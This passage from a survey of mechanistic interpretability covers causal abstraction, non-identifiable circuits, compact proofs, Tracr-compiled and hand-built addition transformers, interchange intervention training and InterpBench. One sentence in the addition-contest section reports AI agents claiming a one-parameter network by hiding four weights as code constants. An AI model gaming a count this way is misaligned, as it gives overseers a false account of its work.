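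In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) object that causal scrubbing and interchange interventions usually compare only outputs. An explanation might predict the right outputs while describing the wrong intermediate steps. They propose translating the network's activations into the explanation's features after every step and checking that they match what the explanation predicts.

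The steps of an explanation need to be checked in sequence as well as one at a time, because errors can accumulate. If an explanation has ten steps and each disagrees with the network on 5% of inputs, the explanation could go wrong on up to half of all inputs. With 20 steps, it could go wrong on every input, so the separate checks guarantee nothing about the whole. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues had tested the parts of their account of modular addition separately but not in sequence. Palumbo and colleagues then tested the parts in sequence, and the account passed.

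### Many explanations, one network

Each of these tests compares one explanation with the network, so a different explanation might also pass. An explanation is called identifiable, a term from statistics, if it is the only one that passes.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies identifiability in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

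There are several ways to compute exclusive-or from simpler logical steps. One is "a or b, but not both", which first works out "a or b" and "a and b". Another is "a without b, or b without a". When both inputs are true, both intermediate values are true in the first algorithm and false in the second.

A single neuron can fit several such steps. Suppose its activation is a + b, where each input is 1 for true and 0 for false, so the activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes "a or b" if we count activations of 1 and above as true, and "a and b" if we count only 2 as true. Both readings are perfectly accurate, and each can lead to several readings of the next layer, so the number of possible explanations multiplies.

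Méloux and colleagues searched in both of the directions that reverse engineers use.

- **From circuit to algorithm.** They ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed exclusive-or without error. Each had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates, for a total of 45,543.
- **From algorithm to location.** They took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that passed every interchange intervention. Both algorithms passed, with 159 different alignments between them.

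The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had only one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had only one alignment. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates. The researchers trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

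The circuit counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues did not require circuits to be minimal, so two circuits that differ by one unnecessary connection count separately. They also didn't require completeness, which would probably have ruled out many of the 85 circuits. But the 159 alignments were minimal, and preferring simpler explanations still left more than one.

Méloux and colleagues accept that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may reasonably do without a unique explanation. This is less satisfactory when the goal is to learn which algorithm the network runs. For that goal, they suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation would have to account for every part of the network and give causal evidence for leaving anything out.

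### Alternatives in pretrained language models

Exhaustive search over a whole language model is impossible, but Yavuz applied the idea to small groups of neurons. The study followed a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from a model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". This showed that the group mattered, but not whether the model needed all 18 neurons or whether removing other neurons could have had the same effect.

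Yavuz wrote 20 questions that each require two facts, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question a model answered reliably, he selected 12 neurons and set them to the activations they have on the simpler first question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In 28 of 32 cases across three models with one to two billion parameters, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, in this example "Simba". Changing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

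Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. Changing the answer rarely required all twelve. In the *Lion King* example, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident in its original answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz calls this finding exploratory because he chose the dividing line after looking at the results from one of the models. The difference may also be partly arithmetical, since the neurons' effects roughly added up, so a small margin takes fewer neurons to overturn and leaves more for a second set.

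The study also differs from that of Méloux and colleagues in what it counts. Two sets of neurons that can each push a model towards "Simba" are not two complete explanations of how it arrives at "Scar", and both might feed into the same mechanism. But Yavuz looked for alternatives only within the 12 selected neurons, so there could be many more elsewhere.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, respond to non-identifiability by asking the easier question of whether two networks work the same way. Their method changes components outside each network's circuit to produce variants that should share its mechanism, then compares the networks' internal activations. If a network resembles the other's variants as closely as it resembles its own, the method treats the two as equivalent. It scores each pair from 0 to 1, with higher scores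 for networks that are harder to tell apart.

To test the method, the researchers hand-wrote six transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. The researchers then made 100 variants of each, using a form of interchange intervention training. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

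On indirect object identification, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within Pythia, a family of open language models. The average between the two families was only 0.13, which agrees with earlier reports that they use different circuits. The method still needs a circuit to decide which components it may change, so an error in that circuit could affect the comparison.

### Causal abstraction and the triviality objection

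To compare a network with an algorithm, a researcher has to translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The researcher can change the network and then translate the result, or translate first and then make the corresponding change in the algorithm. If both orders always give the same result, the algorithm is called a causal abstraction of the network.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses as an example a test of abstract reasoning that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results.

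In the hand-built network, two neurons process the first pair of objects, x₁ and x₂, with activations max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both activations are zero if the objects match, and one is positive if they don't. Equal activations therefore translate to "the first pair matches."

Suppose the pairs are (1, 1) and (1, 0), so the right answer is "not alike". If we replace the two neurons' activations with those from an input whose first pair is (1, 0), the translated verdict on the first pair changes to "different". The algorithm then predicts "alike", and the network should too.

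Networks that learn this task from data usually spread each variable over many neurons. Geiger's group could not match the algorithm to sets of neurons in a trained network, but succeeded after rotating a layer's coordinates so that each variable corresponded to directions that combine several neurons. Their method for finding the rotation, distributed alignment search, in effect trains the translation to pass the interchange test. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains, it replaces a search over individual neurons with a gradient-based search over directions.

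This creates an opening for error, because a sufficiently flexible translation can be trained to pass for almost any algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, if there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be. The proof makes some further assumptions:

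- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

The proof relies mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces different activations, a translation can identify the exact input from them. It can then compute what the algorithm would do and select activations that produce that output, so the translation, rather than the network, carries out the algorithm.

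Sutter and colleagues also showed that this happens in practice. They used a second neural network as the translation to align Pythia models with an algorithm for indirect object identification. The alignment reached 100% accuracy on interchange interventions in untrained models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with trained models that were too small to do the task. When the translation was linear and could only rotate the coordinates, the alignment was nearly perfect only for the largest model after full training.

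One response is to allow only linear translations. But researchers do not know whether networks store all information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Another study found that linear translations can also be misleading.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine. Nothing else in the model reads this neuron. The model also has a direction that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural.

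Let g be the activation of the gender neuron, which is −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine. Let n be the position along the number direction, where a positive value produces a plural verb. "The man next to the counter" might give (g, n) = (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" might give (1, −0.5), so both lead to "is".

Now suppose a researcher treats the diagonal direction halfway between g and n as a single feature. Replacing its value in the first sentence with its value in the second adds 1 to both coordinates, giving (0, 0.5). Since n is now positive, the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The model therefore appears to use the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural, although it never reads the gender neuron. Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature.

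They found a less artificial example in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. They tested the natural hypothesis that the model has a feature for whether to carry a one. They could not find such a feature with a pure rotation, but they could with a slightly more flexible linear translation, and changing the feature changed the tens digit as predicted. But removing the two dimensions that the translation used lowered accuracy only to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Other components might have compensated for the loss, but the result is strong evidence that the model doesn't need this feature to add. An ablation can therefore catch an error that interchange interventions miss.

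### Testing explanations on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the triviality theorem but draw a different conclusion from it. They consider it useful to have a minimal definition under which a network implements an algorithm whenever some translation works, but they think a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on inputs the researcher has not tried.

If a child solves the pairs task with shapes and faces by comparing the two verdicts, the child should also solve it with arrows. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong or too general. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables found with linear translations help predict how language models behave on variations of a task.

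Sutter and colleagues' own experiments support this reply. Their theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When they trained a flexible translation on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, it failed. The translations often worked on new sentences with familiar names, so testing only on those would often have missed the problem.

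Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem with simplified models in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024). They trained transformers on tasks such as matching brackets, then simplified the internal activations by grouping similar ones or keeping only the main directions of variation. The simplified versions behaved much like the originals on familiar kinds of input but less so on new kinds. Sometimes only the original handled the new inputs correctly, and sometimes the simplified version did better. In both cases, an explanation based on the simplified version would have been misleading.

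### Turning an explanation into a proof

Testing on new inputs still leaves some inputs untried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) cover every input by turning an explanation of the network into a proof. They write a program that examines the network's weights and calculates a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy.

The simplest proof of a network's accuracy runs the network on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the network works, and it takes far too long for most networks. A good explanation of the network should allow a shorter proof, for example by showing that many inputs lead to the same calculation. Researchers can therefore grade an explanation by how much it shortens the proof and how close the guaranteed accuracy stays to the true accuracy.

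Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with about 16.8 million possible inputs. The networks have a single attention head, which gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it. The head then copies the numbers it attends to, so the network usually outputs the largest. The table gives averages for three of the 102 types of proof the team compared.

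| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the network into its separate paths and check each one | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation of each path | 2 million | 70.2% |

A false explanation can't raise the guaranteed accuracy above the network's true accuracy, because the program checks the explanation against the weights. If the explanation were that the head favours smaller numbers, the weights wouldn't support it, and the program could guarantee very little.

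An incomplete explanation also lowers the performance that a proof can guarantee. Mean ablation replaces the unexplained parts of a network with average values, but a proof must assume that they take the worst possible values. Suppose an explanation leaves out ten small effects that can each shift a score by 0.1 in either direction. If their directions are random, they largely cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.3. The proof must allow for a shift of 1.0, unless the explanation shows why the effects cannot all point the same way.

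This strictness is also the method's main weakness. In the last row of the table, the guarantee is almost 30 percentage points below the true accuracy, even though the explanation is broadly right. Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of small unexplained errors as a key obstacle to using such proofs. A low guarantee can therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong or that it is correct but leaves out many minor effects.

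### The dispute over group operations

Compact proofs helped clarify a disagreement about networks that learn group operations. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Doing two reorderings in a row always has the same effect as a single reordering. The network is given two reorderings, x and y, and has to name the single one they combine to make. Nanda and colleagues studied addition modulo 113, which is also a group operation, so this task is a more general version of theirs.

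Chughtai and colleagues (2023) extended the rotation account to other groups. Every reordering can be written as a matrix, a grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined reordering. Mathematicians call this a representation of the group. On this account, the network turns x and y into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the result with the matrix for each possible answer.

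Stander and colleagues (2023) studied the same task and the same kind of network, but argued instead that the network sorts reorderings into sets called cosets. One coset, for instance, contains every reordering that moves the second object to the fifth place. On this account, the network works out which cosets the answer belongs to.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes a structure that both teams had missed. The network learns a small set of arrows, which the matrices move onto one another. For reorderings of five objects, the set can be five evenly spaced arrows in four dimensions. Chughtai and colleagues were therefore right that the network uses matrices. The reorderings that move one particular arrow onto another form a coset, which explains why Stander and colleagues found cosets in the same networks.

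To score a possible answer z, the network in effect calculates what remains after undoing x and y. In symbols, this is g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ is the reordering that undoes x. If z is correct, g leaves everything in place. The score is

−Σ (b · gb′) × max(0, a · b − a · b′),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of arrows b and b′, and a is a fixed direction that the network has learned. The dot stands for the dot product, which for arrows of length 1 is larger the more closely they point in the same direction.

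With three objects, for example, the three arrows lie in a plane, 120° apart. The dot product of an arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. If a · b is 2, 0 and −2 for arrows 1, 2 and 3, the second factor in the formula is 2 for the pair (1, 2), 4 for (1, 3), 2 for (2, 3) and zero for every other pair.

If z is correct, no arrow moves, and all three dot products are −0.5. The score is 0.5 × (2 + 4 + 2) = 4. If a wrong z swaps arrows 1 and 2, arrow 2 lands on arrow 1, and the first dot product rises to 1. The score falls to −(2 × 1 − 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5) = 1. The other four wrong answers score 1, −2, −2 and −2, so the correct answer scores highest. In general, the formula penalizes wrong answers for moving different arrows onto each other. Trained networks approximately add up several circuits of this form.

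Wu and colleagues then tested the explanation with a compact proof. Their program uses the explanation to build an idealized version of the network and calculates, for each pair of inputs, how far the correct answer's score leads the highest-scoring wrong answer. It also calculates how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. If the correct answer leads by 5 and no score can be off by more than 2, the real network must still give the correct answer, with a lead of at least 1. If scores can be off by 3, the program cannot count that pair as correct.

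For reorderings of five objects, the program ran three times as fast as trying every input, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee using only the two earlier explanations. This is good evidence that those explanations left out something important, though a better program might still get a useful guarantee from them. For the other 55% of networks, the new explanation may also be incomplete, or the program's worst-case assumptions may be too pessimistic.

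## Building a network that runs a written algorithm

Nobody specified a mechanism for the group-operation networks before training them, so each team had to defend its explanation with tests. Researchers can avoid disputes over how a network works by writing the algorithm first and then building a network that runs it.

### A language for writing transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), the language that Tracr compiles. Every variable in RASP is a list with one value for each token in the text. A program starts with two lists, the tokens and their positions, and makes new lists with three operations.

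| Operation | What it does | Matching part of a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Elementwise map | Calculates a new value at each position from the values already there | An MLP layer |
| Select | Compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition | The attention pattern, which determines where a head reads from |
| Aggregate | Averages, at each position, the values at the marked positions | The output of an attention head |

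Aggregate is the only operation that moves information between positions, just as attention heads are the only part of a transformer that does. RASP also has no loops that run longer for some inputs than for others, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

The program that finds what fraction of the tokens so far are "x" takes three lines:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
so_far = select(indices, indices, <=)
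share = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

The first line gives 1 for each "x" and 0 for any other token. For each position, the second line marks that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the ones and zeros over the marked positions. On the text "a x b x", the program gives 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

| Position | Token | is_x | Marked positions | share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
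| 2 | x | 1 | 1, 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | b | 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | x | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/2 |

An attention head can only average the values it reads, but a programmer can use that average to count tokens. Suppose a head gives equal weight to w selected tokens and to a marker at the start of the text, and reads a 1 from the marker and a 0 from everything else. The average is then 1/(1 + w). An MLP layer can recover w by dividing 1 by this average and subtracting 1, so an average of 1/3 means that the head selected two tokens. Tracr's sorting program uses this method to count how many numbers in a list are smaller than a given one, which determines where that number belongs. A second head then moves the number to that position.

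### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner and colleagues describe six steps by which Tracr turns a program into a transformer. For the "x" program, they work as follows.

1. Tracr draws the program as a graph. In this case, `share` depends on `is_x` and on the positions, and `is_x` depends on the tokens.
2. It lists the values that each variable can take. The list is finite because the network has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum text length. With at most four tokens, `share` can only be 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or 1.
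3. It translates each operation separately. The elementwise map becomes an MLP block, while select and aggregate together become one attention head.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers. The MLP block must come before the head, which averages its output. But Tracr's transformers always start with an attention layer and end with an MLP layer, so the network gets four layers, and the first and last do nothing.
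5. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.
6. It writes everything out as ordinary weight matrices.

Tracr stores a categorical variable, such as the token, using one dimension per possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the actual value and a 0 in the others. It stores a numerical variable, such as `share`, as a number in a single dimension. In this network, 12 of the 14 dimensions hold the input (the token, its position and a constant 1), and the other two hold `is_x` and `share`.

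No other variable may use these dimensions anywhere in the network, because each layer adds its output to the stream. If `is_x` and `share` had a dimension in common, the head's output would mix with the marks it had just averaged.

One neuron would be enough to compute `is_x`, with an input weight of 1 from the dimension for the token "x" and an output weight of 1 to the dimension for `is_x`.

An attention head calculates a score for each pair of positions and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Tracr gives a pair a score of 100 if the program selects it and 0 if not. The start marker gets 50, so the head reads from it only when the program selects nothing else.

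At "b", the third token in "a x b x", the scores are 100 for "a", the first "x" and "b" itself, 50 for the start marker, and 0 for the last "x". Each of the three selected tokens then gets a weight within about 2 × 10⁻²³ of 1/3. The head averages their values, 0, 1 and 0, and writes 1/3 to the dimension for `share`.

Tracr cannot compile every RASP program directly. For example, it does not let a program combine two selections with "or". Adding the two sets of scores would give 200 to pairs that meet both conditions and 100 to pairs that meet only one, so the head would ignore pairs that meet only one whenever a pair that meets both was present. Lindner and colleagues prove that, except in special cases, no other scores solve the problem. The programmer has to combine the underlying variables first, which requires extra dimensions and an extra MLP block.

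A compiled network has a known mechanism, but training it further can make that mechanism uncertain. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more compact by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained only the compression matrix and penalized any difference from the original compiled network in the final output and in the activations after every layer.

The "x" network worked as well with 6 dimensions as it had with 14. The sorting network also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its activations no longer matched the original's. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of activations stayed at about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The compiled network had stored each number's sorted position as a category, with one dimension per position, whereas the compressed network seemed to store it as a single number. The compiler's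 labels therefore no longer described the network exactly, even though training had changed only one matrix and had rewarded agreement with the original at every layer.

### Adding ten-digit numbers by hand

Many entrants in AdderBoard, the contest that Papailiopoulos maintains, work out a transformer's weights without a compiler. They aim to do addition with the fewest parameters, which are the numbers that define a network, mostly its weights. The transformer must contain at least one attention layer and write the sum one digit at a time, with each digit fed back in as input for the next. The code that runs it may not contain anything specific to addition.

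To add in columns, the network has to pair the digits in each column, which it does with attention, then add them and pass on any carry. If each number takes ten tokens followed by a separator, matching digits are 11 tokens apart, so several entries encode positions with waves that repeat every 11 tokens, much like the dial in the modular addition network. Matching digits then have the same position on the dial, and a head that attends equally to both gets their average, which is half their sum.

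Carrying in multi-digit addition is harder because each column depends on the one to its right. A network that writes the lowest digit first can work out the carry from what it has already written.

- In the first column, 7 + 5 = 12, so the network writes 2.
- For the second column, it subtracts the digit it wrote from the sum of the previous two digits: 7 + 5 − 2 = 10. This difference, d, is always 9 or 10 if there was a carry, and 0 or −1 if there wasn't.
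- Two neurons in the MLP layer turn d into a carry of exactly 1 or 0 by calculating max(0, d − 4) − max(0, d − 5). For d = 10, this is 6 − 5 = 1.
- The network adds 4 + 8 + 1 = 13 and writes 3.
- For the third column, d = 4 + 8 − 3 = 9, so there is another carry, and the network writes 1. The answer is 132.

Two of the hand-coded entries in Papailiopoulos's table mention such a pair of neurons among their tricks.

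In April 2026, the smallest hand-coded entry in the table had 10 parameters and the smallest trained entry had 62. In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev and Claude (2026) trained a smaller network, with 57 parameters (Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is a listed author). *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a smaller hand-coded network, with five parameters, which an AI agent designed in eight minutes in October. It answered all 10,010 test questions correctly. It uses a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped step, instead of the two neurons to decide whether to carry.

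These totals depend on the counting rules. AdderBoard counts a parameter once even if the network uses it in several places, and it doesn't count fixed position encodings such as the 11-token waves. Both rules lower the total for the 57-parameter network, which uses the same ten weights for three purposes and another ten fixed numbers to help define its positions.

Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* sets out stricter rules for a similar contest, under which frozen parameters and most other numbers stored with the network count toward the total. The choice of what to count can matter a great deal for networks this small. When Ganesan's agents tried to improve on five parameters, they soon reported a network with one, but they had written the other four weights into the program code as constants. A strict count brought the total back to five.

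### What training finds

Transformers can represent addition with far fewer parameters than trained networks use. The smallest trained network here has about 11 times as many as the smallest designed one.

One reason is that a designer can use exact or extreme values. An entry in Papailiopoulos's table uses a factor of *e*⁸⁰, which is more than 10³⁴, in its attention calculation. Training changes weights in small steps, so it is unlikely to reach such a number.

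Liu's *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* gives a less extreme example. Its network replaces a standard transformer's attention with convolution, which combines a few neighbouring positions using the same weights everywhere. Three weights in the ratio 1 : 10 : 100 and five neurons should in theory be enough for 99.5% accuracy, but weights of such different sizes are hard to learn, and some neurons can get stuck at zero. The network that did learn the task had 181 parameters. Its first-layer weights ended up in roughly the intended ratio, so training could find that part of the solution when it had more parameters.

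The gap between designed and trained networks can change, however. When Zarechnev and Claude wrote their paper, the smallest hand-coded networks they knew of had 36 to 40 parameters, so they estimated that training needed about 1.4 times as many. Smaller designs have since made that estimate look much too low. Better training could narrow the gap. The first two trained entries, by AI coding agents, had 6,080 and 1,644 parameters.

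The solution that training finds also depends on the examples. Long chains of carries, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1, are very rare among random additions. When Zarechnev and Claude trained slightly larger versions of their network, only about one run in ten succeeded. When they started with a high proportion of additions that need carrying and then phased them out on a fixed schedule, all three runs succeeded. Three runs are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a network that fails to learn an algorithm under one training schedule can learn it under another.

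A network that learns a task perfectly may still use a different algorithm from the one a programmer would write. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on eight tasks for which they had RASP programs, giving each network the number of layers and heads that the program requires. On seven tasks, the best network reached at least 99.5% accuracy. But its attention patterns fully matched the program's only on the task of counting how often each token occurs in a text that begins with a start marker.

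In the network that learned to reverse a text, one head behaved just as in the program, while another seemed to have learned a different way of finding the text's length. The networks that learned to sort differed more from the RASP program. That program needs two layers, but networks with one layer did about as well. They appeared to count how often each token occurred and then write the tokens out in order, which works when the alphabet is small. The program could not use this shortcut because it has to work for an alphabet of any size.

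On three of the harder tasks, Weiss and colleagues also tried to steer training towards their programs by penalizing attention patterns that differed from the programs' patterns. The resulting networks were more than 99% accurate and had patterns similar to the intended ones. But an attention pattern only determines where a head reads from, not what it copies or how later layers use that information, so two networks with identical patterns could still run different algorithms.

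### Training towards a specified algorithm

Geiger and colleagues introduced interchange intervention training with their two-neuron example. The method specifies how information should affect the answer. One of their larger experiments uses pictures of four handwritten digits arranged in a square. The answer is the top-right digit if the top-left digit is 0 to 3, the bottom-left digit if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right digit if it is 7 to 9. The algorithm has one variable for each digit, and the researchers assign each variable to a group of neurons.

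Suppose a picture has 2 at the top left, 5 at the top right, 8 at the bottom left and 1 at the bottom right. The correct answer is 5. The researchers then replace the activations of the neurons for the top-left digit with those from another picture, which has a 6 in that corner. With a 6 there, the algorithm picks the bottom-left digit, so the target becomes 8. If the network gives any other answer, training adjusts its weights.

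The quantity that training tries to reduce is

Σ Loss(A(b, s, V), N(b, s, P)),

where the sum covers pairs of inputs b and s. A(b, s, V) is the algorithm's output on b when variable V has the value it takes on s. N(b, s, P) is the network's output on b when P, the part of the network assigned to V, has its activations from s. The loss measures how far apart the two outputs are.

The network processes both inputs during each swap, so a single error can lead to two corrections of the same weights. In the example, the weights that recognise the top-left digit get one correction from the original picture and another from the picture with the 6.

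If the total is zero over all pairs of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network for the variables that the researchers swapped. The algorithm can also be a causal abstraction when the total is above zero. After its single update, the two-neuron network passed all 32 swaps with a loss above zero, because its outputs were on the right side of the threshold but didn't match the targets exactly.

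The triviality objection is weaker against this method than against an analysis of a finished network, because the researchers choose which neurons hold each variable before training and don't train a translation.

The algorithm still leaves much of the mechanism unspecified. In the picture task, for example, the network learns during training how to recognise a handwritten 6. Geiger and colleagues also gave networks the same information as extra labels or extra examples. Across their experiments, interchange intervention training worked better, both on new combinations of familiar elements and on interchange tests.

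### Components outside the intended circuit

Gupta and colleagues use a network that is supposed to calculate 3x + 2 to illustrate what interchange intervention training can miss. The network has three nodes, only one of which belongs to the intended circuit. Suppose the nodes hold 3x, x and −x, and the network outputs their sum plus 2. In the following table, the original input is x = 1 and the replacement values come from x = 4.

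| Intervention | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Output | Output if only node 1 mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| Replace node 1 | 12 | 1 | −1 | 14 | 14 |
| Replace node 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 8 | 5 |

This network always gives the right answer and passes every swap of node 1, so its interchange loss is zero. But nodes 2 and 3 also feed into the output, and their effects cancel out unless someone changes one without the other. A reverse engineer who reported that node 2 affects the output would be right, but the report would count as wrong under an answer key based on the intended circuit.

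Gupta and colleagues call the penalty they added to prevent this the strictness loss:

Σ Loss(y, N(b, s, Q)),

where y is the correct answer for b, and Q is a randomly chosen component outside the intended circuit. If Q plays no part in the task, replacing its activation should leave the answer as it was. In the last row of the table, the loss would penalize the network for giving 8 instead of 5. A further loss rewards correct answers when nobody intervenes.

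Gupta and colleagues used these losses to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 transformers. For 85 of them, the algorithm was a Tracr network compiled from a short program. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 came from an earlier collection. The remaining transformer follows a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit, with one head for each of three steps.

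For the compiled programs, Gupta and colleagues gave the new transformers up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled networks usually had one or two. They assigned each compiled head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new transformer, and each compiled MLP layer to the MLP layer at the same depth. Heads in the new transformer that weren't assigned a compiled head were outside the intended circuit.

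The researchers trained the 16 main transformers until interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on held-out validation inputs. They also set a 100% target for a strict version of this metric, which measures the percentage of swaps outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged.

The weight on the strictness loss may need adjusting to reach both targets. In a trial with four programs, too little weight lowered the strict measure, while too much lowered the ordinary one. Results also varied considerably between training runs for some programs but hardly at all for others.

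### Verifying the finished network

Both targets use interchange interventions, but the networks also trained on these, so Gupta and colleagues tested the finished networks with other ablations. They replaced each component's activation and measured how many outputs changed. For programs that calculate a number, they counted a change only if it was at least 0.05. The table gives the largest effect of any component *outside* the intended circuit for four of the 16 main networks.

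| Network | Activation from another input | Average activation | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" tokens | 9% | 9% | 43% |
| Program 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Program 20 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Program 29 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first two kinds of ablation mostly support the intended circuits. Ablating components outside them had little or no effect, although ablating one component in the "x" network changed 9% of the outputs. But in at least eight of the 16 networks, setting a component outside the circuit to zero (zero ablation) changed some of the outputs. In the network for program 4, most such components had this effect.

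For program 20, replacing the activations of the circuit's components with those from another input changed every output, but setting them to zero (zero ablation) changed none. A researcher who used only zero ablation would have concluded that the intended circuit did nothing and that something outside it mattered.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from constants, which only zero ablation removes. In the 3x + 2 example, suppose instead that node 1 holds 3x and node 2 always holds 2. Swapping node 2's activation changes nothing, so the strictness loss is zero, but setting it to zero lowers every output by 2.

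Gupta and colleagues found that many of the components with a large effect under zero ablation varied little between inputs, as this account predicts. But there were exceptions, including the last MLP layer of one network, and the researchers could not say what these components do. They accept that some of the intended circuits may not be entirely correct, but point out that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

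Ablating everything outside the circuit at once also sharply reduced the accuracy of some networks, especially for programs that calculate a number. This happened even when average activations replaced the original ones. Changing so many components together can put a network in a state that never occurs on real inputs, so the drop doesn't prove that the intended circuit is wrong. But it does mean that researchers can't use the usual faithfulness test to confirm the circuit in these networks.

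The strictness loss also applies only to inputs like those in training. A component that stays constant on them may vary on other inputs and affect the answer. An InterpBench circuit is therefore most reliable as ground truth for the kinds of input and intervention that its builders checked.

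## Training a network whose circuits are small enough to read

For each InterpBench network, the builders chose an algorithm before training. Nobody knows an algorithm for most of what language models do, such as predicting the next token of ordinary text or code. Researchers can still restrict the form of the mechanism, then reverse-engineer what training produces.

Gao and colleagues restricted the number of connections. In an ordinary transformer, each MLP neuron reads from and writes to every dimension, or channel, of the residual stream, so with 2,048 channels it has 4,096 connections. Limiting each neuron to a few connections makes the connections easier to trace. The limit also discourages the network from spreading a concept over many channels, because any neuron that used the concept would need a connection to each of them.

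### Keeping only the largest weights

Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code, most with eight layers and 2,048 channels. After each training update, they kept the weights with the largest magnitudes in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again if a later update made it large enough to displace another. Over the first half of training, they gradually reduced the share of weights they kept, reaching about one in a thousand for the sparsest models.

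The researchers limited activations less strictly, allowing about a quarter of them to be nonzero at each point in the network. They also gave each model a dense table of which tokens tend to follow which. The table is easy to interpret, and it means the few nonzero weights don't have to store common token pairs.

Allowing fewer nonzero weights made the models worse at predicting code but made their circuits smaller. Widening a model without adding nonzero weights improved its predictions and also made its circuits smaller, because the same number of connections could go in more places.

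### Pruning to one task

Even a sparse model has far too many connections to read at once, so Gao and colleagues looked for the part needed for each of 20 simple tasks. In each task, the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one, it must determine whether a variable holds a set or a string, and in another, whether a loop header should continue with "in" or a colon.

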